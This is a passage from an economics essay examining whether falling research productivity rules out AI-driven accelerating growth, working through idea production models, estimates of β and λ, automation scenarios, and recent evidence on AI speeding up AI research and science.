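Estimates of β support the same conclusion. Davidson reports estimates that start from Roodman's growth model. With data on world output since 10,000 BCE, β is about −0.2, which means that research was getting slightly easier. With data from 1000 CE onwards it is 1.3, and with the American research figures it is about 3. The more recent the data, the faster research seems to get harder. If this pattern is real, something about discovery changed, and the second example is the better guide. Davidson warns that the lowest estimate may also reflect one-off changes, such as better research institutions, which would make discovery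 look easier than it was.

The two measures of yield are not comparable, though, because Kremer divides by the whole population and Bloom and colleagues divide by the number of researchers. TFP growth per American has fallen only about 4.5-fold. Most of the 41-fold fall comes from a larger share of national effort going into research, which dividing by the whole population doesn't capture.

The same problem affects the earlier centuries. World population rose 5.3-fold between the year 1 and 1800. If β was 3 throughout, λ was 1 and land's share was a quarter, technology improved by about half, which made research 3.5 times as hard. The yield per person would still have stayed constant if the share of people trying to improve technology had also risen 3.5-fold, say from one in 1,000 to one in 290. That is quite a modest change for a period that brought universities, printing and instrument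 makers. Davidson notes that Charles Jones's own model of very long-run growth includes a rise in the research share around the industrial revolution.

Research productivity would then have fallen 3.5-fold while growth accelerated, and the fall would not be visible in Kremer's line. The modern fall is much faster per year, but technology also roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s. If β is 3, tripling technology makes research 27 times as hard, so a single value of β could fit both periods. The speed of the modern fall is therefore weak evidence of a break between them.

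Kremer also points out that a constant yield per person could mean either that research never got harder, or that it did but larger populations made each researcher more effective, for example because people in cities exchange ideas and specialise. Population figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Population growth also stops being a useful measure of technological progress in the nineteenth century, when technology began to raise incomes as well as population. The American research series starts only in the 1930s. No measure covers the end of the acceleration and the decades before and after it.

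### The year the acceleration ended

Whether the two periods overlap depends on when the acceleration ended. In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, Scott Alexander argues that growth was hyperbolic until about 1960 and then stopped accelerating because population growth did. The singularity is the date at which a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity. In 1960, three electrical engineers, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published such a curve for world population. It had the population, now a little over 8 billion, becoming infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, though Kremer presumes they were joking.

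American research productivity fell about fivefold between the 1930s and the 1960s. If Alexander's date is right, world growth was still accelerating while research productivity fell, as in the first example.

The fall in research productivity is easy to overinterpret, because it was in one rich country and much of the acceleration came from population growth elsewhere. In the leading economies, income per person had stopped accelerating by about 1900. Even the population figures don't show a clear break in 1960. When Kremer gives longer periods more weight, a statistical test finds little sign of a break before the last two observations, which start in 1970 and 1980. Without the weights, the test does find an earlier break.

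### Harder ideas and better ways of finding them

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find but expects growth to speed up again. In *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, he argues that people also get better at finding ideas, by searching more efficiently and putting in more effort, and that growth depends on whether this outweighs the rising difficulty. Progress was extremely slow among hunter-gatherers, even though they had every easy discovery still ahead of them, so difficulty can't be all that matters. Crawford concludes that better means of search have usually outpaced rising difficulty and that the recent slowdown is an aberration, and he sees no reason to expect the long-run pattern to change.

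The hunter-gatherer argument is a good reply to anyone who infers slower growth directly from harder discovery, but it is much weaker as a forecast. Research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it has fallen even though it already includes the benefit of better tools, since a researcher who finds more ideas with a computer counts as more productive. So since the 1930s, the growing difficulty of finding ideas has outweighed gains in researchers' efficiency, and growth has continued because research effort multiplied. For most of history, effort rose because population did. Population growth is now slowing, which is a reason for the pattern to change, and Crawford's short post doesn't address it.

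Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Coefficient Giving) grants that important ideas may be getting harder to find, but points out that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. It concludes that nobody can be sure whether this time is different.

Davidson compares the slowdowns by how much the economy grew during each. Between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, growth was slower than in the preceding thousand years, and the world economy grew only 1.7-fold. Between 1200 and 1400 it didn't grow at all. Since 1970 it has grown 5.4-fold without its growth rate rising. In the leading economies, growth has been steady for about 120 years, during which output has increased 10- to 15-fold. The present pause has lasted fewer years than the first, but the economy has grown much more during it. Davidson takes this as weak evidence that the pause has a systematic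 cause rather than being just bad luck.

World output in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 fell between the 20th and 30th percentiles of what Roodman's model would have predicted from earlier data. Results that low should occur about a quarter of the time, so the shortfall could still be due to chance.

### The ignorance story

Davidson also describes an "ignorance story" for people who distrust all these theories. Growth has risen enormously over ten thousand years and has been steady at the frontier for the last 150, and nobody knows for certain why in either case. A forecaster in this position should give some weight to both trends, favoring the recent one for the next few decades and the long one after that, and some weight to the chance that both are poor guides.

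Falling research productivity should not change such a forecaster's view much, because any strong conclusion from it would need a theory of how research produces growth. The ignorance story mainly counts against forecasts that rule out acceleration by assumption, and it does not justify confidence that growth will accelerate. For example, two statistical forecasts that Davidson reviews treat growth as fluctuating around a fixed average of about 2%, which puts growth of 30% more than 25 standard deviations away. Both were fitted only to data since 1900, which contain no lasting rise in growth.

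Davidson thinks the ignorance story is reasonable but gives more weight to the population account. That seems right to the extent that the population account explains both trends with the same equation. Its difficulties with dates and land's share are a good reason to still give the ignorance story some weight.

### How far to lower the forecast

The table applies the method of the 200 histories to each view. It starts from a 50% chance of renewed acceleration, which already accounts for steady growth since 1900. The middle columns are rough judgements of how many histories in each hundred would show falling research productivity, and other people could reasonably choose different numbers.

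| If this view is right | Fall occurs if acceleration is over | Fall occurs if it has only paused | New chance, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier discoveries have been made | 95 in 100 | 50 in 100 | 34% |
| Decline is largely measurement | 90 in 100 | 75 in 100 | 45% |
| Ideas raise growth less | 90 in 100 | 70 in 100 | 44% |
| Population stopped rising with income | 95 in 100 | 90 in 100 | 49% |

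The depletion view supports the largest cut, since a long fall is what one would see if opportunities were running out for good. A lull between two great waves of invention would look much the same, as Cowen would expect, which is why the second number isn't lower. It isn't higher because computing was a major new field and still didn't stop the fall. Someone who started at 10% instead of 50% would end up at about 6%.

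If much of the decline is a measurement problem, the remaining fall is perhaps 11- to 15-fold, which does less to distinguish between the two hypotheses. Philippon's linear model of TFP is stronger evidence against renewed acceleration, but it is based on the growth record, which the starting figure already includes.

On the third view, the forecast depends on whether the obstacles between research and growth are permanent. Slow diffusion and heavy regulation could both ease, so research productivity would fairly often fall even if acceleration had only paused. The fall still lowers the probability of renewed acceleration more than it does on the population view, because obstacles that have lasted for decades may well persist, and they would also weaken the effect of any future surge in ideas.

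On the population view, falling research productivity barely changes the forecast, because the view predicts it before, during and after a pause in acceleration. Births no longer rise with income, however, which gives the view's advocates a strong reason to doubt that growth will accelerate by itself. Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth this century at only about 2% if nobody develops AI that can replace human workers, but considers 5% to 10% reasonable too. In the models behind that judgement, once population has stopped responding to output, changing β from 0.5 to 3 does not affect whether growth accelerates.

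## Could AI researchers overcome diminishing returns?

Richer societies can still build more machines, even though they stopped having more children. If machines could do research, more output would again lead to more researchers, whose ideas would raise output further, without any change in births.

Someone who holds the depletion view can accept this and still expect growth to fade, because AI researchers would be searching the same dwindling pool of ideas as human ones. With β at 3, each doubling of technology makes research eight times as hard. If λ is 1, growth accelerates only if the same doubling lets the world run more than eight times as many AI researchers. Whether it does depends mostly on what AI can do besides research.

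### Machines do the research, people make the goods

Suppose AI can do everything a researcher does, but farms, factories and shops still need people. Let K be the capital stock, which now includes the computers that do research, let L be the number of people at work, and let *a* be capital's share of output, which is about a third.

1. Output is A × K^a × L^(1−a).
2. If people invest a steady share of output, K eventually grows in proportion to output. With L constant, K is then proportional to A^(1/(1−a)).
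3. If a fixed share of capital does research, the number of effective researchers grows in proportion to K, and the idea production function becomes

growth of A = constant × A^(λ/(1−a) − β)

Growth accelerates only if λ/(1−a) is greater than β. With a at 1/3 and λ at 1, the left side is 1.5, well short of a β of 3. Doubling technology lets the economy build 2.8 times as much capital and so run 2.8 times as many AI researchers, but it also makes research eight times as hard, so growth falls by about two thirds.

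With a constant number of human researchers it would have fallen by seven eighths, so automation helps. If population grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 0.67% a year in the long run instead of 0.33%. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), a review of the main models, Trammell and Korinek get a smaller rise, from a third of population growth to a half. In their simpler version, capital grows only in proportion to technology.

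They also describe a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) in which machines do part of the research and people do the rest. The condition is the same, except that a smaller exponent, the one on capital alone, replaces λ. If machines account for half of research in this sense, the left side drops from 1.5 to 0.75. Partly automating research is therefore even less likely to make growth accelerate by itself.

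AI researchers could still cause a large temporary surge in technological growth. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips' total computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. If the number of AI researchers kept doubling at that pace, technology could grow by about 28% a year even if β is 3.

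But the need to pay for chips limits how long this surge can last. Americans spend a little under 2% of GDP on information-processing equipment. If that spending had to double every ten months, it would equal all of GDP in about five years. Cheaper chips would prolong the surge, but output can't grow fast enough to sustain it as long as human workers make most goods.

The conclusion is sensitive to β, which is estimated from human research. Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why AI research might face weaker diminishing returns. A company can run many copies of its best model, so average ability needn't fall as the workforce grows, as Ekerdt and Wu found it did among people. Extra computing power can also go into larger models instead of more copies, while adding human researchers always means adding separate brains that communicate slowly. And some ideas may be hard to find only because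 a person can't keep many earlier ideas in mind at once.

Ekerdt and Wu's corrected estimate of 0.9 for β would be low enough for growth to accelerate, but the correction for ability explains only part of the difference between that estimate and Bloom and colleagues' 3.1. Applied to Bloom and colleagues' figures, the correction lowers β only to about 2.5, so automating research alone would probably not be enough to accelerate growth.

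### Machines make the goods too

If machines can also do all the work of producing goods, including more machines, labour no longer limits output. Capital then plays the role that population played in Kremer's model, and the condition for acceleration is again that λ/γ exceeds β. Here γ is the share of output that goes to land and other natural resources, the only inputs that investment cannot increase.

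Trammell and Korinek put that share below 5% and see no clear rise in it. With γ at 0.05 and λ at 1, λ/γ is 20. Even if γ were 0.10, the ratio would be 10, more than three times the modern estimate of β. In that case, doubling technology would make research eight times as hard but eventually support about a thousand times as much capital, and so a thousand times as many researchers.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reach the same condition in a different way. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimates, they find that growth accelerates if a 1% increase in everything that investment can increase, including AI workers, raises output by more than 0.68%. A factory that could increase all its inputs by 1%, including land, would produce 1% more. If resources that investment can't increase, such as land, have a 5% share, output rises by 0.95%, which is still above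 the threshold.

So a high β is no obstacle here, and the model already includes the finding that ideas are getting harder to find. But "eventually" could take a long time. Machines take time to build more machines, just as population took time to grow in Kremer's model, and the economy's growth rate can't greatly exceed the rate at which factories can copy themselves.

Natural resources could also become scarcer than their present share of output suggests. If nothing can replace them, their share will rise as machines multiply. Trammell and Korinek's reasoning implies that growth would keep accelerating until that share was high enough that the condition for acceleration no longer held. At β = 3.1, that means about a third of output, so growth could accelerate for a long time before slowing. They also point out that sunlight delivers energy to the earth's surface more than 5,000 times as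 fast as people use it.

The hardest assumption to meet is that machines can do all the work. Trammell and Korinek reviewed national statistics in 2025 and found no sign that this was close to happening. Capital still complemented labour instead of replacing it, and growth was not rising. They add that these statistics may give hardly any warning if automation begins in research.

### Software that improves itself on the same computers

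AI could also speed up its own development before it transforms anything else. Suppose an AI company has a fixed amount of computing power, and let A now stand for the efficiency of its software, meaning how much work the AI does on a given computer. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Effective researchers are then proportional to A, and

growth of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

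Progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1 for software, rather than for the whole economy. Small differences in these values determine whether it speeds up or slows down. If λ is 1 and β is 0.83, doubling efficiency makes research 1.8 times as hard but provides twice as many researchers, so progress speeds up by about an eighth. If β is 1.2 instead, progress slows by about an eighth.

The best-known estimate of λ/β comes from Eth and Davidson (2025) at the research organisation Forethought. As Trammell and Korinek report it, the computing power needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year across language models, computer vision and other fields, so efficiency has roughly doubled. The number of AI researchers has grown slightly more slowly than efficiency, which puts λ/β above 1.

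The ratio of efficiency growth to growth in research effort depends on what counts as effort. If the number of researchers grew by 50% a year, the continuous growth rates were 69% for efficiency and 41% for the workforce, so the ratio is about 1.7. But AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. If progress depended only on experiments, and computing power grew as fast as the stock of Nvidia chips, at a continuous rate of about 83% a year, the ratio would be 0.8.

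If people and computers matter equally, research effort grew by about 62% a year, and the ratio is 1.1. With fixed computing power, the ratio would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate, because better software multiplies only the workers, not the machines they experiment on. These figures are illustrative and rest on an assumed workforce, but they show how an estimate above 1 can be correct without implying acceleration.

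The method also divides one average growth rate by another, which Epoch AI's survey *Estimating Idea Production* calls unreliable. And some of the measured gains may depend on bigger computers. In a hypothetical example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a technique makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient but large ones four times as efficient. If computing power stayed fixed, AI researchers would never reach the larger gain. Davidson thinks this weakens the case only slightly if companies measure progress every few months, as they probably do, but wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

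Research on chips easily passes the same test, since Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply a ratio of about 5, but that loop also needs factories to make the better chips. Software can be copied at almost no cost, so a self-accelerating loop could start there. It would speed up economic growth only once the better AI did something useful in the rest of the economy.

### Tasks that stay slow

Research and production each consist of many tasks, and the ones that machines can't speed up may limit the rest. All three calculations leave this out, because they treat research or production as one activity that machines either can or can't do.

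Suppose half the time in a research project goes to analysis and half to laboratory work. If AI makes the analysis a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over half as long as before. Even if the analysis took no time at all, the project would only go twice as fast. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call slow but essential tasks, like the laboratory work here, "weak links".

Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the same logic to the whole economy. As machines take over more tasks, people concentrate on fewer of them and become more productive at each. In their model, if a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks becomes automatable each year, output can grow at a steady exponential rate without accelerating, even when people do only a small share of the work. This result no longer holds once machines can do every task. So the economic debate depends less on how many tasks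 AI can do than on whether any essential tasks still require people.

Experiments may be one such task. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however many AI researchers there are. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which extra research can't raise the growth rate of technology above a fixed ceiling. Bloom and colleagues' data can't rule this out, because they can be used to estimate only the ratio λ/β, and both numbers could be very small. If λ is 1 and β is 3, ten times as much research initially makes the growth rate ten times as high. If λ is 0.1 and β is 0.3, the ratio is the same, but the growth rate initially rises by only about a quarter.

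Research might also need information that comes only from economic activity, such as how a product fails in use or how people do their jobs. If so, AI companies could not improve their software indefinitely on a fixed number of computers. They would have to wait for the economy to grow, and their feedback loop would be no stronger than it is when people make the goods.

If ideas still arrive but raise growth less, some weak links lie outside research. AI researchers could produce many inventions that firms adopt slowly. Firms might also become less willing to pay for inventions, because an inventor profits only until someone overtakes the invention. Ando and colleagues estimate that this already happens much sooner than it used to. In a variant of their model, Aghion and colleagues find that partly automating research can lower growth, because AI speeds up one stage of invention and so shortens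 the time during which the other stage is profitable.

These arguments are better reasons for doubt than the size of β. They don't rule out accelerating growth, though, because a weak link limits growth only until a machine can do the task or someone finds a way around it. For example, simulations might replace some experiments, and robots could run others day and night.

### Hammond's argument from falling research productivity

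Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, connects research productivity to explosive growth most directly. In FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he says that Bloom and colleagues' findings "would seem to severely undercut" forecasts that rely on self-reinforcing research. Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a while, and he doubts that growth will ever stay at 30% a year.

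Rewriting the three conditions in terms of λ/β makes the inference easy to test.

| What machines do | λ/β must exceed | Estimate of λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Research, while people make goods | 0.67 | 0.32 for the US economy |
| Research and all production | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.32 for the US economy |
| AI research on fixed computing power | 1 | Probably above 1 for software, but very uncertain |

Hammond is right about the first row. If people still make the goods, the measured decline in research productivity is steep enough to stop growth from accelerating. In the second row, the decline is not nearly steep enough to do so. For the third row, we need an estimate of the decline in software, and we can't infer much about that from the economy-wide figure.

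Hammond anticipates part of this reply and predicts that the ratio of 0.32 will "trend towards zero" without a major technological breakthrough. To prevent acceleration under full automation, the ratio would have to fall below the resource share, a drop of more than threefold if the share is 10% and more than sixfold if it is 5%. This is possible, since a thin upper tail in Kortum's model makes research harder without limit. But Hammond's prediction is about ideas nobody has found yet, and the fall in research productivity since the 1930s does not establish it, because a constant ratio of 0.32 would produce the same fall.

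Hammond also objects that these models produce steady growth from capital alone only if returns are exactly constant. This is a fair criticism of older models, but it applies less to Erdil and Besiroglu's, in which growth accelerates across a wide range of returns.

Another objection in the essay is that growth spread over ever more products could be slower than growth in any one of them. A pizzeria might become more productive the more pizza it makes, but eventually customers will want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help with those. Bloom and colleagues measured single products because of this possibility, and found that research productivity had fallen there too. Their economy-wide ratio of 0.32 already includes whatever effort went into new products.

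Hammond's better argument concerns weak links, and it doesn't depend on whether ideas are getting harder to find. Hammond quotes Charles Jones's claim that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", and adds that rising incomes increase demand for work that people prefer other people to do. Washington, for example, still has human baristas even though machines can make coffee. If people keep paying for human work, and it becomes a large share of what they buy, the economy never reaches the second row of the table.

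### Is AI research speeding up?

AI companies are now the best place to look for the feedback loop, because their models already do some of the research. But faster progress isn't enough to show that the loop works or that research productivity has risen, because effort in AI has also grown very quickly.

In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

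If OpenAI had also put in seven times as much effort, research productivity would not have changed. The forum user gw makes a similar point in *gw's Shortform* (2026), which suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, released two years of accumulated human research at once and caught up on computing power. The jump would then come from delayed input. This explanation is plausible and fits the timing, though gw doesn't claim to have proved it.

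Loss is also an incomplete measure of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply and pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broad indexes of AI capabilities don't show the break seen in OpenAI's loss data. METR tentatively attributes this discrepancy to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

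METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives more direct evidence about the feedback loop. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities had recently advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI probably caused most of the speed-up, and it saw no strong diminishing returns so far. The assessment discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of this. METR also warns that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

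Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, identifies three links needed for AI progress to become self-accelerating rather than just twice as fast. Better AI has to provide more research labour, more labour has to increase total research effort even if computing power grows no faster, and more effort has to make AI better. Davidson finds the first link much stronger than expected and the last a little stronger.

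Computing power could hold progress back at the middle link. Davidson argues that the speed-up refutes the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra computers, because growth in computing power had not accelerated. But if labour and computers matter equally, as in the earlier example, AI could double research effort by quadrupling the labour. So the evidence also fits a loop that is too weak to accelerate. Davidson similarly concludes that it "still could go either way".

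Earlier gains also came partly from more input. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a previous speed-up to the months when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At the time, developers were using more computing power to train models by reinforcement learning and to run them. One of Epoch's four measures, which allows a model only five attempts at a task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

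Bloom and colleagues' method counts money spent on chips for research as research effort, just as it counts wages. If an AI company triples its research spending relative to wages and doubles its rate of progress, its research productivity has fallen by a third, even though progress has accelerated. For the feedback loop, it matters where the extra effort came from. If investors paid for it, the acceleration ends when they stop increasing their spending, but if it came from better AI, the next improvement in AI can add more effort.

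### Proofs, papers and saved hours

Mathematics has the fewest weak links of any science because proofs don't require a laboratory. AI has now solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. For example, gw mentions that an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

Such proofs are evidence against one version of the depletion view. Mathematicians had searched hard around these problems for a long time without success, which can look just like exhaustion, but AI systems still found proofs there. However, a list of solved problems doesn't measure research productivity unless we also know how much computing power went into both the successful and failed attempts. Theorems also don't usually raise TFP soon after they are proved.

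In other sciences, most of the evidence so far is about time saved. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week and that they spend most of that time on more research. In a 40-hour week, that is like having about a fifth more researchers. With β at 3, a permanent increase of that size would eventually make technology only about 6% more advanced than it would otherwise be.

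The survey also supports the argument about weak links. Scientists said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong need to check AI's output. Writing about the same study in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that AI helps much less in the laboratory. OpenAI's own data fit this pattern. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied the messages of 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's AI use.

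*How scientists use Claude* (2026), Anthropic's study of 207,000 research sessions, estimates how much more of scientists' work AI could do. Its lead authors include Ben Jones, who proposed the burden of knowledge. The Chinese outlet 新智元 gives the figures in *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026). If scientists made full use of what AI can already do, it could take over 27% to 52% of their hours, depending on the field, with a median of 38%. Research output would about double in computer science and statistics. If AI did everything, output would rise 16-fold.

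These are scenarios, not measured gains. They also describe a one-time increase in research effort, while acceleration requires effort to keep growing faster. With β at 3, a single 16-fold increase would eventually make technology about 2.5 times as advanced as it would otherwise be. That would be a very large gain, but growth would then return to its old rate unless AI researchers kept multiplying.

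In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) expect AI to help scientists mainly by improving their judgment about which questions and designs to try, and think human judgment will remain essential. If they are right, the number of human scientists will continue to limit research. AI's recent results in mathematics are a reason to doubt that human judgment will remain essential in every field.

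### More researchers, fewer directions

Even if individual scientists work faster, science as a whole may not make discoveries faster. Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 41 million papers. The analysis found that scientists who use AI produce more and advance faster in their careers, but that science as a whole concentrates on a narrower range of topics. If many researchers converge on the same questions, they duplicate more of each other's work, and λ falls.

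*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measures this narrowing in 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. It uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers give every keyword equal attention and approaches 1 if they give it all to a single keyword. The coefficient stayed flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. More than half of the researchers who changed fields moved into AI.

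Lu and colleagues also tracked new ideas, counting a noun as a live idea if at least ten papers used it in each of two consecutive years. After each breakthrough, the number of live ideas rose to a higher peak than before and then fell more steeply. They conclude that a successful approach draws people away from the alternatives that the next breakthrough would have to build on. Unlike in ordinary depletion, the ideas would still be there, but too few people would be looking for them.

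New nouns are a crude measure of new ideas, and Lu and colleagues don't treat the decline after the latest breakthrough as settled because they have so few years of data on it. AI capabilities also improved rapidly while researchers' attention narrowed. Concentrating on one approach may well be the fastest way to make progress while it keeps working, so any downside would appear only later.

Language models don't seem to have started the narrowing. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that computer science had been narrowing almost steadily since 2015, slightly more slowly after 2021. Topics in mathematics and physics stayed as varied as before. Biology and medicine appeared to narrow, but largely because of standard passages about licences and authors' contributions, which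 make unrelated papers look alike.

If AI systems come to do most research, they could duplicate each other's work more than human scientists do, because thousands of copies of one model may tend to try the same things. But a company could instruct its copies to pursue different approaches, which is easier than persuading thousands of scientists to leave a fashionable field. Estimates of λ, the parameter for duplication, come from human research, so they can't show which effect would be larger.

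## What each view implies for when growth could accelerate

The idea production function, which predicts growth from research, can also be used in reverse to estimate roughly how much research faster growth would require and how quickly that research would have to be done.

### How much research a boom would need

Suppose TFP growth rises from 1.5% to 10% a year and stays there for ten years. Let β be 3.4, Bloom and colleagues' 2017 estimate for the American economy, and let λ be 1.

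1. The growth rate has to become 6.7 times as high, so research effort must first rise 6.7-fold.
2. While technology grows by 10% a year, research gets harder by 34% a year (3.4 × 10%). Effort must grow at that rate just to keep growth from falling.
3. After ten years technology is 2.7 times as advanced and research is 30 times as hard. Effort therefore ends up at 6.7 × 30, or about 200 times its starting level.

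These are continuous rates, so growth of 34% means about 40% more effort each year. American research effort has grown by 4.3% a year since the 1930s, and at that pace a 200-fold rise would take more than 120 years. People also could not supply that increase. The forum essay *Could AI accelerate economic growth* puts the number of people in research and development worldwide at about 20 million, and 200 times that would be 4 billion, roughly half of everyone alive.

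The required effort falls quickly if β is lower. The table repeats the calculation with β = 2.5, which Bloom and colleagues get from another wage series, and with β = 0.9, which Ekerdt and Wu estimate after correcting for researchers' ability. The last column shows how long the whole increase in effort would take if effort grew by a factor of 2.5 every year.

| β | First jump in effort | Growth in effort after that | Effort after ten years | Time needed at 2.5 times a year |
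|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 6.7 times | 34% a year | 200 times | 5.8 years |
| 2.5 | 6.7 times | 25% a year | 81 times | 4.8 years |
| 0.9 | 6.7 times | 9% a year | 16 times | 3.1 years |

Duplication has the opposite effect. If λ is one half and β is 1.7, their ratio is the same as in the first row, but the first jump in effort has to be 44-fold, and effort ends up about 1,300 times as high.

TFP growth of 10% is also more than most forecasters mean by double-digit growth. As long as people make the goods, income per person eventually grows about one and a half times as fast as TFP, so income growth of 10% would need TFP growth of 6.7%. With β at 3.4 and λ at 1, research effort would have to rise about 43-fold over the ten years to reach that rate.

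### Is computing power growing fast enough?

The figure of 2.5 times a year comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026), which estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about that much a year since 2024. The total computing power in use has grown faster, multiplying by about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total will eventually grow at that rate too.

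Even 2.5-fold growth a year is far more than the calculation requires, because after the first jump, computing power would only have to grow 1.4-fold each year to hold TFP growth at 10%. Better chips and software also get more work out of the same computing power. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power.

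The obvious weakness of the comparison is that computing power isn't research. Trammell and Korinek estimated that the chips in existence in early 2026 could run about as many AI researchers as there are human ones, but only if AI software were as efficient as the brain. Suppose AI research is worth a hundredth of human research today. If computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, AI would catch up in about five years. So the starting point matters less than it seems to, provided computing power keeps growing this fast and AI can do every part of research.

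Neither condition is certain to hold. Sales were growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and have grown more slowly since. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI equipment and buildings. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the leading labs' compute has grown faster than the world total because they have taken a larger share of it, which they can't do forever.

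Counting AI agents gives a similar result. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist, about half of the 4 billion researchers above. But that estimate assumes that the agents run on cheap models, and most agents will answer customers' questions or write routine code. Computing power is growing fast enough for a boom lasting several years, even at a high β, but it is much less certain that it will be used for research that raises productivity outside the AI industry.

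### The four views compared

The table shows what each view implies. The second column gives the yearly growth of American income per person, and the dates are rough judgements.

| View | Growth without AI | What would have to change | How soon | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier discoveries have been made | About 0.7%, and falling | Vastly more research, or a rich new field | About six years of rapid growth in AI research; decades for a new field | Progress per unit of research rises in several fields at once |
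| Decline is largely measurement | About 1% | The same, but with less extra research | Two or three years sooner | Physical measures of progress pull ahead of official growth |
| Ideas raise growth less | About 1.4%, as since 2000 | Markets and institutions that spread ideas faster | Years after reforms, whenever those come | Lagging firms catch up with leading ones |
| Population stopped rising with income | Towards 0.3%, or zero if population shrinks | Machines that replace people in research and production | The 2030s or 2040s, if forecasts of full automation are right | Machines do most of the work of making more machines |

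On the depletion view, a boom is possible but hard to sustain. If research effort did rise 200-fold over the ten years and then stopped growing, TFP growth would halve within three years and fall to 2.3% after ten, with β at 3.4. A forecaster who holds this view can therefore expect a decade of very fast growth from AI without expecting a permanent change. If ideas become rarer more quickly further up Kortum's distribution, even 200 times the effort will not be enough.

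A new field would make ideas easier to find again, but it would probably take a long time to raise growth. Gordon dates the great inventions of the second industrial revolution to between 1870 and 1900, and the fastest growth in output per hour to between 1920 and 1970. The shortest gap between those periods is twenty years. With the same delay, a field that opened today would begin to raise growth noticeably in the late 2040s. AI might shorten the delay, but much of the earlier delay came from replacing factories and rewiring homes, which better research does little to speed up.

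If the measurement view is right, growth could accelerate sooner, for two reasons. If researchers have become less able on average, β is lower, and the table above shows how much that matters. If statisticians have missed growth, β is also lower, and the starting growth rate is higher. Suppose true TFP growth was about 2% throughout, half a percentage point above the official 1.5%. Then β would be about 2.5, and ten years of 10% growth would require about 60 times the present research effort instead of 200 times.

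It could also be hard to tell when acceleration has begun, because statisticians may record the benefits of AI late or not at all. Jones checks for unmeasured growth by looking at manufacturing, where it should be smallest because manufacturing is usually considered the best-measured part of the economy. Yet TFP growth in American manufacturing fell from 1.6% a year before 2003 to 0.4% afterwards, a much steeper fall than in private business as a whole. This is evidence against a large unmeasured boom up to 2021, when the manufacturing data end.

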